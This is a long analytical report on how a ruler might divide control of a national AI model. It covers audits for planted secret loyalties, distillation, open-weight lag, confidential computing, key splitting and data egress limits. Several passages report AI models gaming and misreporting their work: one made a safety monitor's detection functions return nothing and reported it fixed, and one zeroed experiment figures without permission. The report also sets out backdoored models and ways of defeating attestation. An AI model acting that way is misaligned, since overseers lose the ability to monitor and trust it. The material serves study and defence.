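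The automated auditor by itself flagged only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, and averaging over thousands of them hid it. In one conversation, a model asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported that the service was fixed. An inspector who saw only the final report would have concluded that the repair had worked. The experiment had one human auditor and five models, and nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, as a real plotter would have.

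For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, and trained the models not to confess. One behavior was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to plant each behavior and two to discourage confession, which produced 56 models. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

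An auditing agent that could only chat with the model found the behavior in 35.5% of runs, and the best additional tool raised that to 58.0%. On the hardest group of models, success averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool beat plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. The scoring was lenient, since the agent could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. A ruler given ten guesses, at most one of them correct, would still have to decide which to believe.

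Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity improved results on the easiest models, but did slightly worse than conversation alone on models trained more strongly against confessing. Often the tool turned up a relevant clue, but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion from it. A more capable auditor might do better, but a more capable model might also be better at hiding.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied the closest case to the autocrat's problem. They gave three sizes of Qwen, an open-weight model, a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. When a user already held extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged extreme acts in his favor. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations designed to bring it out, and the models showed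 it toward a different politician in at most 1%.

The auditors could talk to the models but not look inside them. Lamerton and Roger gave them different amounts of information and scored 30 responses for each combination of model, method and information. Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a secret loyalty might exist, or when they also knew the kind of situation that triggered it but not whom it served. Once they knew the politician's name, the best method caught the loyalty in 17% of responses, and most methods caught it far less often or never. Zero detections in 30 responses is still compatible with a true detection rate of nearly 10%.

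Autocrats do have one advantage in that they can usually name the people they fear. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible beneficiary against each possible trigger and comparing the results. They warn that this quickly takes too much computing, since each pair might need 20 long test conversations. Six suspects and 100 triggers would require 12,000 conversations, which a state with its own data centers could probably run. Guessing the right triggers would be harder, and the beneficiary might be a colonel whom nobody suspects.

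Inspecting the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for suspiciousness. When one in eight conversations in the data was harmful, five of the seven top-rated conversations were harmful. When about one in 32 was harmful, one of the three top-rated conversations was. A single find like that would be enough to start an investigation. But Lamerton and Roger caution that other researchers have found ways to prepare data that pass such checks, and inspectors need access to the data, which the trainers hold.

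These experiments may not predict how audits would fare against a real plot. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of tools for explaining AI behavior, notes that results on planted behaviors can vary a lot with how the researchers trained the model. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviors planted by narrow training are easier to find than those that arise more diffusely. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* still lists as open questions whether examining a model's internals can reveal a secret loyalty and whether anyone can remove one. On present evidence, an audit can much more easily give a ruler reason to suspect a model than to trust it.

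### Training and testing as a fourth role

The three-agency division also has this problem. Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping a system secret), availability (keeping it running) and integrity (making sure nobody has tampered with it). Banerjee and Aarne think integrity gets the least attention in AI. The reference case neglects it too, because no agency is responsible for checking that the model is sound.

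Builders who kept no copy of the model could still have trained a hidden loyalty into it before handing it over. The digital fingerprint would not reveal this, because it shows only that the file hasn't changed since the ruler approved it. The security service would guard a corrupted model as carefully as a sound one and release its key for every proper request.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the trainers have the same 10% chance of joining a plot as any other agency, and that they can plant a working loyalty. If an audit catches 58% of planted loyalties, as the best tool did in AuditBench, the plot gets through 4.2% of the time. If it catches 22.2%, the plot gets through 7.8% of the time. Dividing the keys, the machines and the users had reduced the plotters' chances to 1%, or 3.6% with a shared crisis. A ruler who divided those three but neglected training would therefore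 leave plotters an easier route.

Training and testing are therefore a fourth role that someone has to hold, and every candidate poses some risk to the ruler. The risks in this table are inferences, except the one from project leaders, which is Forethought's view.

| Who trains the model | Why the ruler might choose it | What he risks |
|---|---|---|
| Security service | It keeps secrets and looks for disloyalty already. | One chief would control both the model's loyalties and the keys. |
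| Infrastructure agency | Training takes place on its machines. | A model loyal to the agency would serve it during ordinary jobs, so it would need no key. |
| Army | It knows what military systems have to do. | Every other agency would use a model that the generals had shaped. |
| State laboratory or firm | It has the engineers. | Forethought thinks project leaders are the likeliest people to plant a secret loyalty. |
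| The ruler's own office | It has no separate chief. | Anyone there with the skill to do the work would become his most dangerous subordinate. |

Dividing the training work among teams doesn't necessarily protect a model. Either holder of half a bomb can prevent its use, but one dishonest team may be enough to corrupt a model. If four teams handle four stages, each has a 10% chance of disloyalty and nobody checks their work, the chance that at least one tampers is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If two people from rival agencies must approve every change and decide independently, the chance of tampering falls to 1% at each stage and about 4% overall.

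Some safeguards for this already exist. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* recommends approval by several parties, code review, limits on access, and keeping individual employees away from sensitive stages. An attacker from outside the training process has to get in through access points the defenders control, and is likely to leave traces in the logs, data or code history. These measures suit a distrustful autocrat. They are weaker against the person in charge of the process, who appoints the reviewers and can exempt himself from the rules. Approval also protects the ruler only if the approvers can recognize tampering.

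It would make sense to separate the testers from the trainers and give the testers the training data, the code and a readable copy of the model, but that copy would give the ruler another custodian to worry about. Testers from a rival agency would also have a motive to find disloyalty where there was none. In one of Lamerton and Roger's strictest tests, the smallest unmodified model, which had been given no loyalty, still produced loyal-looking answers 70% of the time. In a country where an accusation of disloyalty ends in prison, a security chief could use a result like that to get rid of the best engineers, and the ruler could not tell whether the accusation was true.

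The United States has a related conflict of interest. Policy Gradients, a policy publication, observes that the only American agencies able to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which has great leverage over the companies that build the models. An autocrat would probably not object to this arrangement, because he would want the testers to confirm that the model was loyal only to him. They would have a strong incentive to tell him that it was.

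### The model as one more subordinate

Even an honest builder might deliver a model that does not do what the ruler wants. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that autocrats have usually been brought down by their own subordinates, and that an AI given authority may do the same. He thinks such a takeover is much more likely than a robot rebellion, and easier in an authoritarian state than in a democracy. In his view, it only requires the people at the top to "develop enough trust in the algorithm".

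His reason, given in the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, is that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. An AI that won over a dictator would meet much less resistance. The argument applies most strongly to a ruler who makes AI answer to him alone, since he has removed the people who might have contradicted the AI.

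Veitch, a legal scholar in Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies, because the power of autonomous AI escapes all law and government. He compares it to air pollution and market crashes, which no autocrat can stop at the border. The comparison is weak for a model running on state-owned computers, because someone can turn off the electricity. Harari's claim requires less, because the AI does not have to escape anything if the ruler keeps taking its advice.

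Neither man offers a case of an AI that has captured a government, but there is evidence that current systems sometimes override the people they work for. Anthropic's alignment research blog describes tests in which AI models worked on laboratory research they objected to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced numbers the experiment depended on with zeros, let the run appear successful, and disclosed the change only when asked directly. Several other models also intervened without permission but disclosed it. Researchers arranged these tests, which don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. But nobody had planted the behavior, so vetting the engineers would not have prevented it.

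Dividing control among agencies does little to stop a model from giving dishonest answers, because their checks cover only the request and the software. If the army asked for a supply plan and the model secretly changed a figure, every key and signature would still be valid. The agencies might not notice the error on their own either, because they would probably all use the same model to check their work.

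Dividing control would still leave more people able to stop the model than loyalty to the leader alone would, since each agency keeps its veto. Those people need a way to notice that something is wrong. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control for this, which means assuming that a model may be compromised, monitoring its actions and blocking the harmful ones. The monitor would have to belong to an agency other than the operator, and the model should not be able to edit it. The saboteur that emptied Anthropic's safety monitor under the guise of repairing it had been given that access.

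## The case that AI cannot be held like a warhead

Dividing control among agencies and building a loyal machine both assume that a ruler can decide who has the best AI. The opposing view is that he can't, because model weights lack the properties that made warheads easy to lock away. A warhead is a single heavy object that keeps its value in storage, goes unused in ordinary times and reveals little about its design.

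| | Nuclear warhead | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The thief has one warhead and the depot is one short. | The thief has a full copy and the original is still there. |
| Storage | It keeps most of its value for years. | Newer models overtake it within months. |
| Ordinary use | None | Constant, by many people |
| Learning from its use | Outsiders get hints about the design at most. | Outsiders can train an imitation on its answers. |

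Most of the evidence about models comes from competition among AI companies. No state is known to have tested whether it holds for rival agencies, so applying it to an autocracy is an inference.

### Copies and inventories

A depot commander can discover that a warhead is missing by counting, but a weights custodian can't detect theft this way, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. The file can also be small enough to fit on a portable drive. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at about a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they would fill about a terabyte.

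The custodian could keep the master copy in a bunker, but a state that used the model widely would have working copies on thousands of machines. Unless encryption stops the people who run those machines from reading the weights, one dishonest technician could steal a copy.

The clearest evidence of what happens after a copy gets out comes from developers who publish weights on purpose. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that anyone can then pass on copies, remove the safeguards and run the model on private systems that nobody monitors. The developer can never withdraw it. A secret theft would do less damage at first, since the thief has reasons not to share, but the ruler would be no better able to recover every copy.

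### How quickly a model falls behind

An old warhead can still destroy a city, but a model's value depends much more on what other models can do, and they improve quickly. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led it for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

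Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 models on the index at its release in November 2025. About a year later it ranked 61st of 240, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*.

The seven-week figure describes several companies racing one another, and a ruler with one national model would not have to replace it that often. A model also keeps its abilities after a better one appears. But the ruler would still have to replace his model from time to time to keep up with foreign rivals. Each replacement would require another handover from the builders to the custodian, which would give someone another chance to keep a copy.

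The reference case assumes that the builders keep nothing, but they would probably want access to the current model while working on the next one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains that companies routinely train smaller, cheaper models on the answers of their larger ones.

A warhead can deter an enemy while in storage, but an AI model produces nothing while locked away. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect large numbers of AI agents to rival a skilled workforce. A ruler who wanted that workforce would have to give thousands of clerks, engineers and officers daily access to the model, and anyone who collected enough of its answers could build an imitation.

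### Rebuilding a model from its answers

Distillation is training one model on another's answers. An imitator sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, saves the replies, and trains a weaker model to give similar replies to the same questions. The most useful replies include the reasoning that the stronger model writes out before it answers, because the weaker model can then learn the method as well as the result.

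In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had accused at least seven companies. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, with a peak of nearly three million a day. Every request included an instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning, and Alibaba used the results to train three versions of its own Qwen model. Anthropic attributed another 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and 12.1 million in two weeks to DeepSeek.

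The NSA, CISA and FBI take a similar view in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and say that it significantly shortens development.

These accusations come from a competitor and its government. Moonshot denied making its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much of a model's ability came from copied answers.

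Companies can make copying harder. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning imitators extracted by 90% to 99%. But Anthropic expects the contest with imitators never to end, and it has not yet seen a very sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around its defenses, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. When the safeguards spoiled one company's attempts to copy a new Claude model, that company switched to an older Claude model and to another laboratory's model.

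An autocrat's army would find distillation easier than these companies did. As an authorized user, it would need no fake accounts, and millions of requests could pass for ordinary work. Someone would have to read the army's requests to notice the copying. The security service would probably want to read them, but the army would probably object. The ruler could hide the model's reasoning from the army, but officers would then find it harder to check the model's advice.

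The army would still need chips to train the imitation, which would probably be weaker than the original. It might also not bother copying, since it could download a good model for free.

### What an excluded agency can still run

Epoch AI measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index. It rises to six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with. An earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so open models had not been closing the gap.

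Later estimates are mostly similar. Mozilla, which favors open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, 2026.

Hacking ability probably matters more to a plotter than a general score. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well on hacking tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

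The true gap may be larger. Epoch AI cites some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for public tests, which would inflate their scores. According to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also don't always release their best models. Half a year seems a fair but very uncertain working estimate.

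If one agency locked up the best model, the others would be about half a year behind, as long as they had chips. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot has published the weights of its recent model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the French company Mistral those of its recent model Large 4. A security service could not stop anyone from running these models by refusing to release its key.

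A downloaded model would change the reference case considerably. It would give the infrastructure agency a complete system, and the army would need only enough chips to run it. The security service would gain the least because it lacks a large data center.

Custody of a national model protects only its advantage over the best model that anyone can download. In a country without a leading AI company, the national model might be worse than the best open one. The ruler would then be guarding little more than any secret data used to train it.

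### When half a year would matter in a coup

A lag in months translates roughly into a difference in what models can do. Mozilla measures models by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, judged by how long those tasks take a skilled person. It estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lag implies that the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one can. If the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one can handle tasks of about seven hours.

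The Capabilities Index suggests a larger difference. When Epoch AI launched it, a 5-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of task length. By that conversion, which may no longer hold, the 8-point gap would mean tasks about three times as long.

Much of the work in a coup would fall well under either limit. Plotters would want to translate intercepted messages, draft announcements, sort officers by likely loyalty and work out which roads to block. Mozilla thinks open and closed models can both do jobs that take less than eight hours. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, likewise judge GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same coding and agent tasks as the closed models that businesses pay for. For such work, it would matter little to the plotters that the security service had a newer model.

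The gap would matter more when one side's AI was trying to break into networks that the other side's AI was defending. AISI sees the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix weaknesses before open models of similar ability arrive. A ruler would be safer if loyal agencies used their half-year this way. If they left the weaknesses unfixed, the older model might be good enough to break in. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

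Half a year could also matter if the best model had just made an unusually large advance. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its lag estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them. Forethought describes the danger of a few people having AI that nobody else can match, and that danger would be greatest in the months after such a jump. Giving the security service sole custody of the new model would create that danger.

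The same delay would matter more if progress were faster. If task length doubled every month instead of every 5.5 months, a 4.4-month delay would mean a 21-fold difference in task length instead of a 1.74-fold one.

Open models might also fall further behind if companies stopped giving them away. Alibaba has published many of its models, but it launched Qwen4-Max in November 2026 only as an online service, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Governments could also restrict publication. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, and China has drafted controls on weights. Custody would not protect much unless foreign companies and governments stopped supplying the ruler's rivals, and he has little influence over that.

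### Guarding the chips instead

The nuclear comparison works better for chips than for weights. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, which governments could track and restrict to limit who got the bomb. They expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. They also want governments to protect weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, so they don't think controlling chips is enough.

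Data centers are harder to take secretly than model weights. Stolen chips leave empty slots, and a data center can't be sent over a network. It also needs buildings, cooling and a large supply of electricity, all of which other agencies can see and measure. An army with an afternoon's access to both doesn't get to keep the machines, but it may keep a copy of the weights forever.

A lead in chips can also last longer than a lead in models. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months. If one agency had a hundred times another's computing power and bought no more, the smaller agency, growing at that pace, would need 6.6 doublings, or nearly four years, to catch up. An agency that wanted the equivalent of today's best model could wait about half a year and download one.

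Having more chips doesn't necessarily produce a much better model. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* puts American computing power at around ten times China's and the resulting lead in model ability at about seven months. For a ruler, the main benefit of extra chips would be running more copies of a model at once.

### The same model with a hundred times the chips

Suppose all secrecy has failed and two agencies have the same model. One is loyal to the ruler and can run 10,000 copies at once. The other is plotting against him and can run 100. Each job below takes one copy an hour. All the numbers are invented.

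| Work | One-hour jobs | Loyal agency | Plotting agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a day's messages from 500 senior officials | 500 | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Search 2,000 government programs for security holes | 2,000 | 1 hour | 20 hours |
| Review one day's activity of 200,000 soldiers and officials | 200,000 | 20 hours | 83 days |

The loyal agency is a hundred times faster only when it has enough work to fill its machines. It reads the officials' messages five times faster, because most of its copies have nothing to do.

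The plotters couldn't watch the whole state, or take it over by having millions of AI copies do the work of soldiers and clerks. But they could study the people around the ruler and look for a way into his communications. Because they would choose the date, they could finish a 20-hour job the week before. The loyal agency would have to use its extra capacity in advance, to repair networks and watch for plots, because its speed might not help once the coup began.

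More computing power can also improve a model's work on a single task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a test of GPT-5.3 Codex by Lyptus Research. With a budget of two million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, it could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, and with ten million it could handle 10.5-hour tasks. That is about 1.8 doublings. Hacking ability in the study doubled every 5.7 months, so using five times as many tokens gave about the same gain as ten months of progress. An agency with an older model might therefore outperform one that had the newest model but lacked the computing power to run it for long.

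However, the plotting agency in the example could also use ten million tokens on each of a few important tasks. AISI's simulated network attacks used up to 100 million tokens a run, which cost about $85 with two of the closed models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. The smaller agency would struggle to make thousands of such attempts at once. Extra tokens also stop helping at some point. On a simulated attack with 32 steps, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

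A thief with too little uranium for a bomb has nothing he can detonate, but a thief with a few chips can still run a few copies of a model. A ruler who relied on guarding chips would therefore have to leave potential plotters with almost none. In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier. The ruler can most easily guard the large collections of chips needed to run many copies at once.

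Guarding them also makes whoever runs the data centers more dangerous. In the reference case that is the infrastructure agency, which could load an open model without asking anyone. If the ruler split the data centers among the agencies, each would have working AI of its own. He might do better to leave the machines with the infrastructure agency and give the security service control of their electricity supply and their guards. Cutting the power would stop the chips whatever model they were running, including an open model that needs no encryption key.

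## Can one agency run a model it cannot copy?

The reference case assumes that the infrastructure agency can run the national model without being able to read its weights. Ordinary encryption can't ensure this, because it protects the weights only while they are stored or sent over a network. A chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, so the administrator of an ordinary server can copy them from memory during operation.

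Confidential computing is the main attempt to let an agency run a model it cannot copy. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), confidential computing for AI combines hardware that proves which program is running, encrypted memory, and narrow channels for data going in and out. The model runs in an isolated area of the processor. The server's owner can start or stop the model or unplug the server, but shouldn't be able to look inside that area.

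### From a locked file to an answer

Mithril Security has built a small version of this arrangement. Its *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a tool for letting a borrower run a model on his own premises when the custodian who owns it doesn't trust him with the weights. The company demonstrated the tool on an Intel server processor with COVIDNet, a small model that reads medical images. The steps worked together, but a leading language model is vastly larger.

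In the reference case, the security service encrypts the weights and gives them to the infrastructure agency, which can store as many encrypted copies as it likes. When the army requests a job, the agency starts the approved program in the protected area of a server. The server's processor and AI chips then produce an attestation, a signed report containing a fingerprint that identifies the software they loaded and a random number the security service has just sent. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.

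The security service checks the signatures, the random number and the fingerprint. If they are correct, it sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so the agency's technicians can relay the key but not read it. The server decrypts the weights there, and the army sends questions and receives answers.

| Step | Who can refuse | Who could cheat |
|---|---|---|
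| Lock the weights | Security service | The builders or the security service could keep a readable copy. |
| Start the program and send the attestation | Infrastructure agency | The agency could forge a report if it had a chip's signing key. The program's writers could hide a leak in it. |
| Check the attestation and release the key | Security service | It could release the key to a machine running a different program. |
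| Run the model | Infrastructure agency, by cutting the power | The agency could try to read the memory of its own server. |
| Send tasks and read answers | Army | It could train an imitation on the answers. |

The people who write the program could also steal the weights. An attestation identifies the program that started but doesn't show that it is safe. If the writers hid an instruction in an update to copy the weights elsewhere, and both agencies approved the update, every later check would succeed. Each agency should read the source code, build the program separately and compare the fingerprints of the two builds.

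Mithril Security's tool also gives the custodian control after the model has started. Before each answer, the protected program checks with the custodian's server whether the borrower has any allotted requests left. If the custodian shuts down that server, the model stops answering. This would let the security service stop a copy that had been running for weeks, fixing a weakness of the reference case. However, a broken cable would also stop the model, so an army that used it for air defense would object.

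The protection slows the server only a little. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026), two employees of the company Confidential.ai, ran the same workloads with protection on and off, using one server with eight Nvidia B200 chips, a recent type used for AI. With good settings, protection made a model answer about 1–3% more slowly, and training was 10–13% slower.

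The chips' calculations ran at full speed, and the delay came from encrypted traffic between parts of the server. Each command to a chip took about 12 millionths of a second longer. In a test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When the researchers bundled the commands into one package, the step took only 4% longer. Poorly configured software lost 30–40% of its speed.

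*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports similar overhead for answering questions, under 7% for an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter version. Each B200 has about 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight could hold a one-terabyte model with room to spare. Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread over several servers, where they expect protection to be harder. They also assumed that the security works and measured only its overhead.

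### Two of three keyholders

In this sequence the security service can unlock the weights by itself, unless the ruler uses the two-of-three split of the key discussed earlier. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a key this way in 1979.

Suppose the key is 7. Whoever divides it picks a random number, say 5, and forms the line 7 + 5x. The arithmetic wraps around at 13, so 14 becomes 1. The security service gets the line's value at x = 1, which is 12. The infrastructure agency gets the value at x = 2, which is 17 and wraps to 4. The army gets the value at x = 3, which is 22 and wraps to 9.

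Two points are enough to find a line. If the infrastructure agency and the army combine their shares, they can see that the line rises by 5 between x = 2 and x = 3. Going back two steps from 4, to x = 0, gives 4 − 10 = −6, which is 7 on the clock, so the key is 7. The army alone knows only that the value at x = 3 is 9. Every possible key from 0 to 12 fits that share, each with a different random number, so the army learns nothing about the key. Real systems use the same method with numbers nearly 80 digits long.

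The key shares have to be combined somewhere, and whoever controls that place learns the whole key. The natural place is the server's protected area, with each agency checking the attestation before it sends its share. The two-of-three probabilities calculated earlier therefore depend on that area being secure. If it isn't, a thief can get the key even when two agencies do everything properly.

Whoever creates the key might also keep a copy. The three agencies can avoid this by each contributing random numbers, so nobody ever holds the complete key. They can't protect the weights this way, because the builders had a readable copy before anyone encrypted it.

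### Calculating on weights that stay locked

Even when several agencies share the key, the whole model is readable inside a server whenever the model runs. Cryptographers have two ways to avoid this, but both are very slow.

Secure multi-party computation splits every weight among several parties into pieces that are meaningless on their own, and each party calculates with its own pieces. Suppose a weight is 5 and two agencies hold 12 and −7, which add up to 5. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, each agency multiplies its own piece by 3, giving 36 and −21. These add up to 15, though neither agency has seen the 5.

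Neural networks also contain steps that depend on a number's full value, such as replacing a negative number with zero. Neither agency can do this from its own piece, so they have to exchange disguised messages, and a large model has an enormous number of these steps. According to *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026), these steps cause delays that make the method unsuitable for interactive use.

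*Federated Inference* (2026) reports that this kind of software ran 50 to 200 times slower than normal in experiments with small models on a laptop, not counting the time needed to send data between parties. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on AI services, reports that three parties running a seven-billion-parameter model take about five minutes per token. At that rate, a hundred-word answer of roughly 130 tokens would take about 11 hours.

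Like the ruler's division of control, the method relies on the parties not colluding. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), which made a leading two-server method 1.24 to 1.5 times faster, assumes that at most one of the two servers is dishonest and that this server still follows the procedure. Two agencies that joined the same plot could add their pieces together and recover the weights.

The other method, fully homomorphic encryption, lets one computer calculate on encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer that only the keyholder can read. It is improving quickly. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues) reported that Llama-3-8B took 366 seconds to process a 128-token question on one Nvidia H100 chip. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues) reported 94.5 seconds for a similar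 task on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight.

Those times cover only reading the question. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) ran GPT-2 small on an H100, which took 4,630 seconds to read the question and then 544 seconds to write each token of the answer. GPT-2 small dates from 2019 and is roughly eight thousand times smaller than a trillion-parameter model.

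These systems also leave the weights exposed, which defeats the ruler's purpose. They were designed to keep a cloud company from reading its customers' questions, and the company's server holds the weights in readable form. Fan and colleagues state that the systems don't protect the weights. Hiding the weights as well would take more computation, because multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder than multiplying an encrypted number by a known one. The security service would also hold the key that decrypts the answers, so it could read all the army's results unless the agencies shared control of that key too.

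### A model that needs everyone's permission

The closest published work to a model with several political owners is *Consensus Learning with Multi-Party Perturbation Triggers for Secure Model Access* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). It builds the permission requirement into the model's training instead of encrypting the weights. Five participants take turns distorting an image, each in a private way, and the model should classify the image correctly only after all five have done so. Training uses correct labels for fully distorted images, random labels for untouched ones, and wrong labels for images with forged distortions.

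The method worked on small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of pictures in ten categories, one protected model classified 93.33% of the pictures correctly when all participants gave permission, compared with 93.08% for an ordinary model. Without permission, it got 0.56% right. An attacker with information from three of the five participants did better on some models, but never got more than about 15% right on CIFAR-10. The method also worked with 20 participants.

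A model that is right only 0.56% of the time must be able to recognize the picture and avoid the correct answer, because blind guessing among ten categories would be right 10% of the time. That ability is still in the weights, and a thief might be able to bring it out with further training. Zhang and colleagues gave their attackers a complete copy of the model, but they report only attempts to forge the distortions, not to retrain the model. They also did not test the method on language models.

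*OML* addresses the related problem of letting people run a model on their own machines while requiring cryptographic permission from the model's owner for each use. Its setup has one owner instead of several. For now, an autocrat who wanted an agency to run a leading model at a useful speed without being able to copy it would have to rely on confidential computing.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than answers, so defenders have a simpler safeguard, which is to limit how much data can leave. A one-terabyte model is eight trillion bits, so a thief with sole use of a line that carries ten billion bits per second could send it out in about 13 minutes. If the line were limited to one gigabyte a day, the theft would take 1,000 days, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

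*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for defending AI developers against the most capable states, recommends enforcing a limit on outgoing data in hardware and setting it according to the size of the model. A technician who took over the servers' software still could not raise the limit.

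One gigabyte holds about 250 million tokens of plain text, enough for 250,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. A planning staff would never need that many in a day, but a government that used the model in every ministry might. At 100 gigabytes a day, a thief hiding in the traffic could take the whole 1,000-gigabyte model in ten days. If ten data centers each had a limit of one gigabyte a day, a thief with help at all of them could take it in 100 days. Rounding the weights to fewer digits would shorten the theft but somewhat reduce the quality of the stolen copy.

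Defenders can keep the limit on outgoing data low by sending out less. The SL5 standard suggests removing the model's written reasoning before sending its answers. *Haiku to Opus* proposes that the most capable model answer only very short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text. Text also compresses better than weights, so lowering the limit can affect thieves more than legitimate users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends allowing a message out only in reply to an incoming request, and notes that Anthropic already limits outgoing data.

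These limits would work well against a corrupt technician, a foreign hacker or the army. They would do much less against the infrastructure agency, which already has the chips and the building. If it could read the weights inside the data center, it could run them there without sending anything out. Its staff could also carry the weights out on a disk unless guards searched them. Another agency would at least have to control the device that enforces the limits, since no agency can be trusted to limit itself.

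### When the owner of the machine is the thief

Confidential computing has been weakest against an owner with physical access to the server. In the autumn of 2025, university researchers in the United States and Europe published several ways to defeat it on Intel and AMD server processors by tampering with the connection between a processor and its memory. The equipment cost between about $50 and $1,000. The chip makers had left out some of the checks that would have revealed tampering so that the processors could encrypt very large memories at full speed.

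In one of these projects, TEE.fail, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University extracted the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. With a stolen key, an attacker can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. They also used a stolen key to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, which depends partly on the processor beside them. In the reference case, the security service would receive a normal-looking report and send the decryption key to a machine whose memory the infrastructure agency could read.

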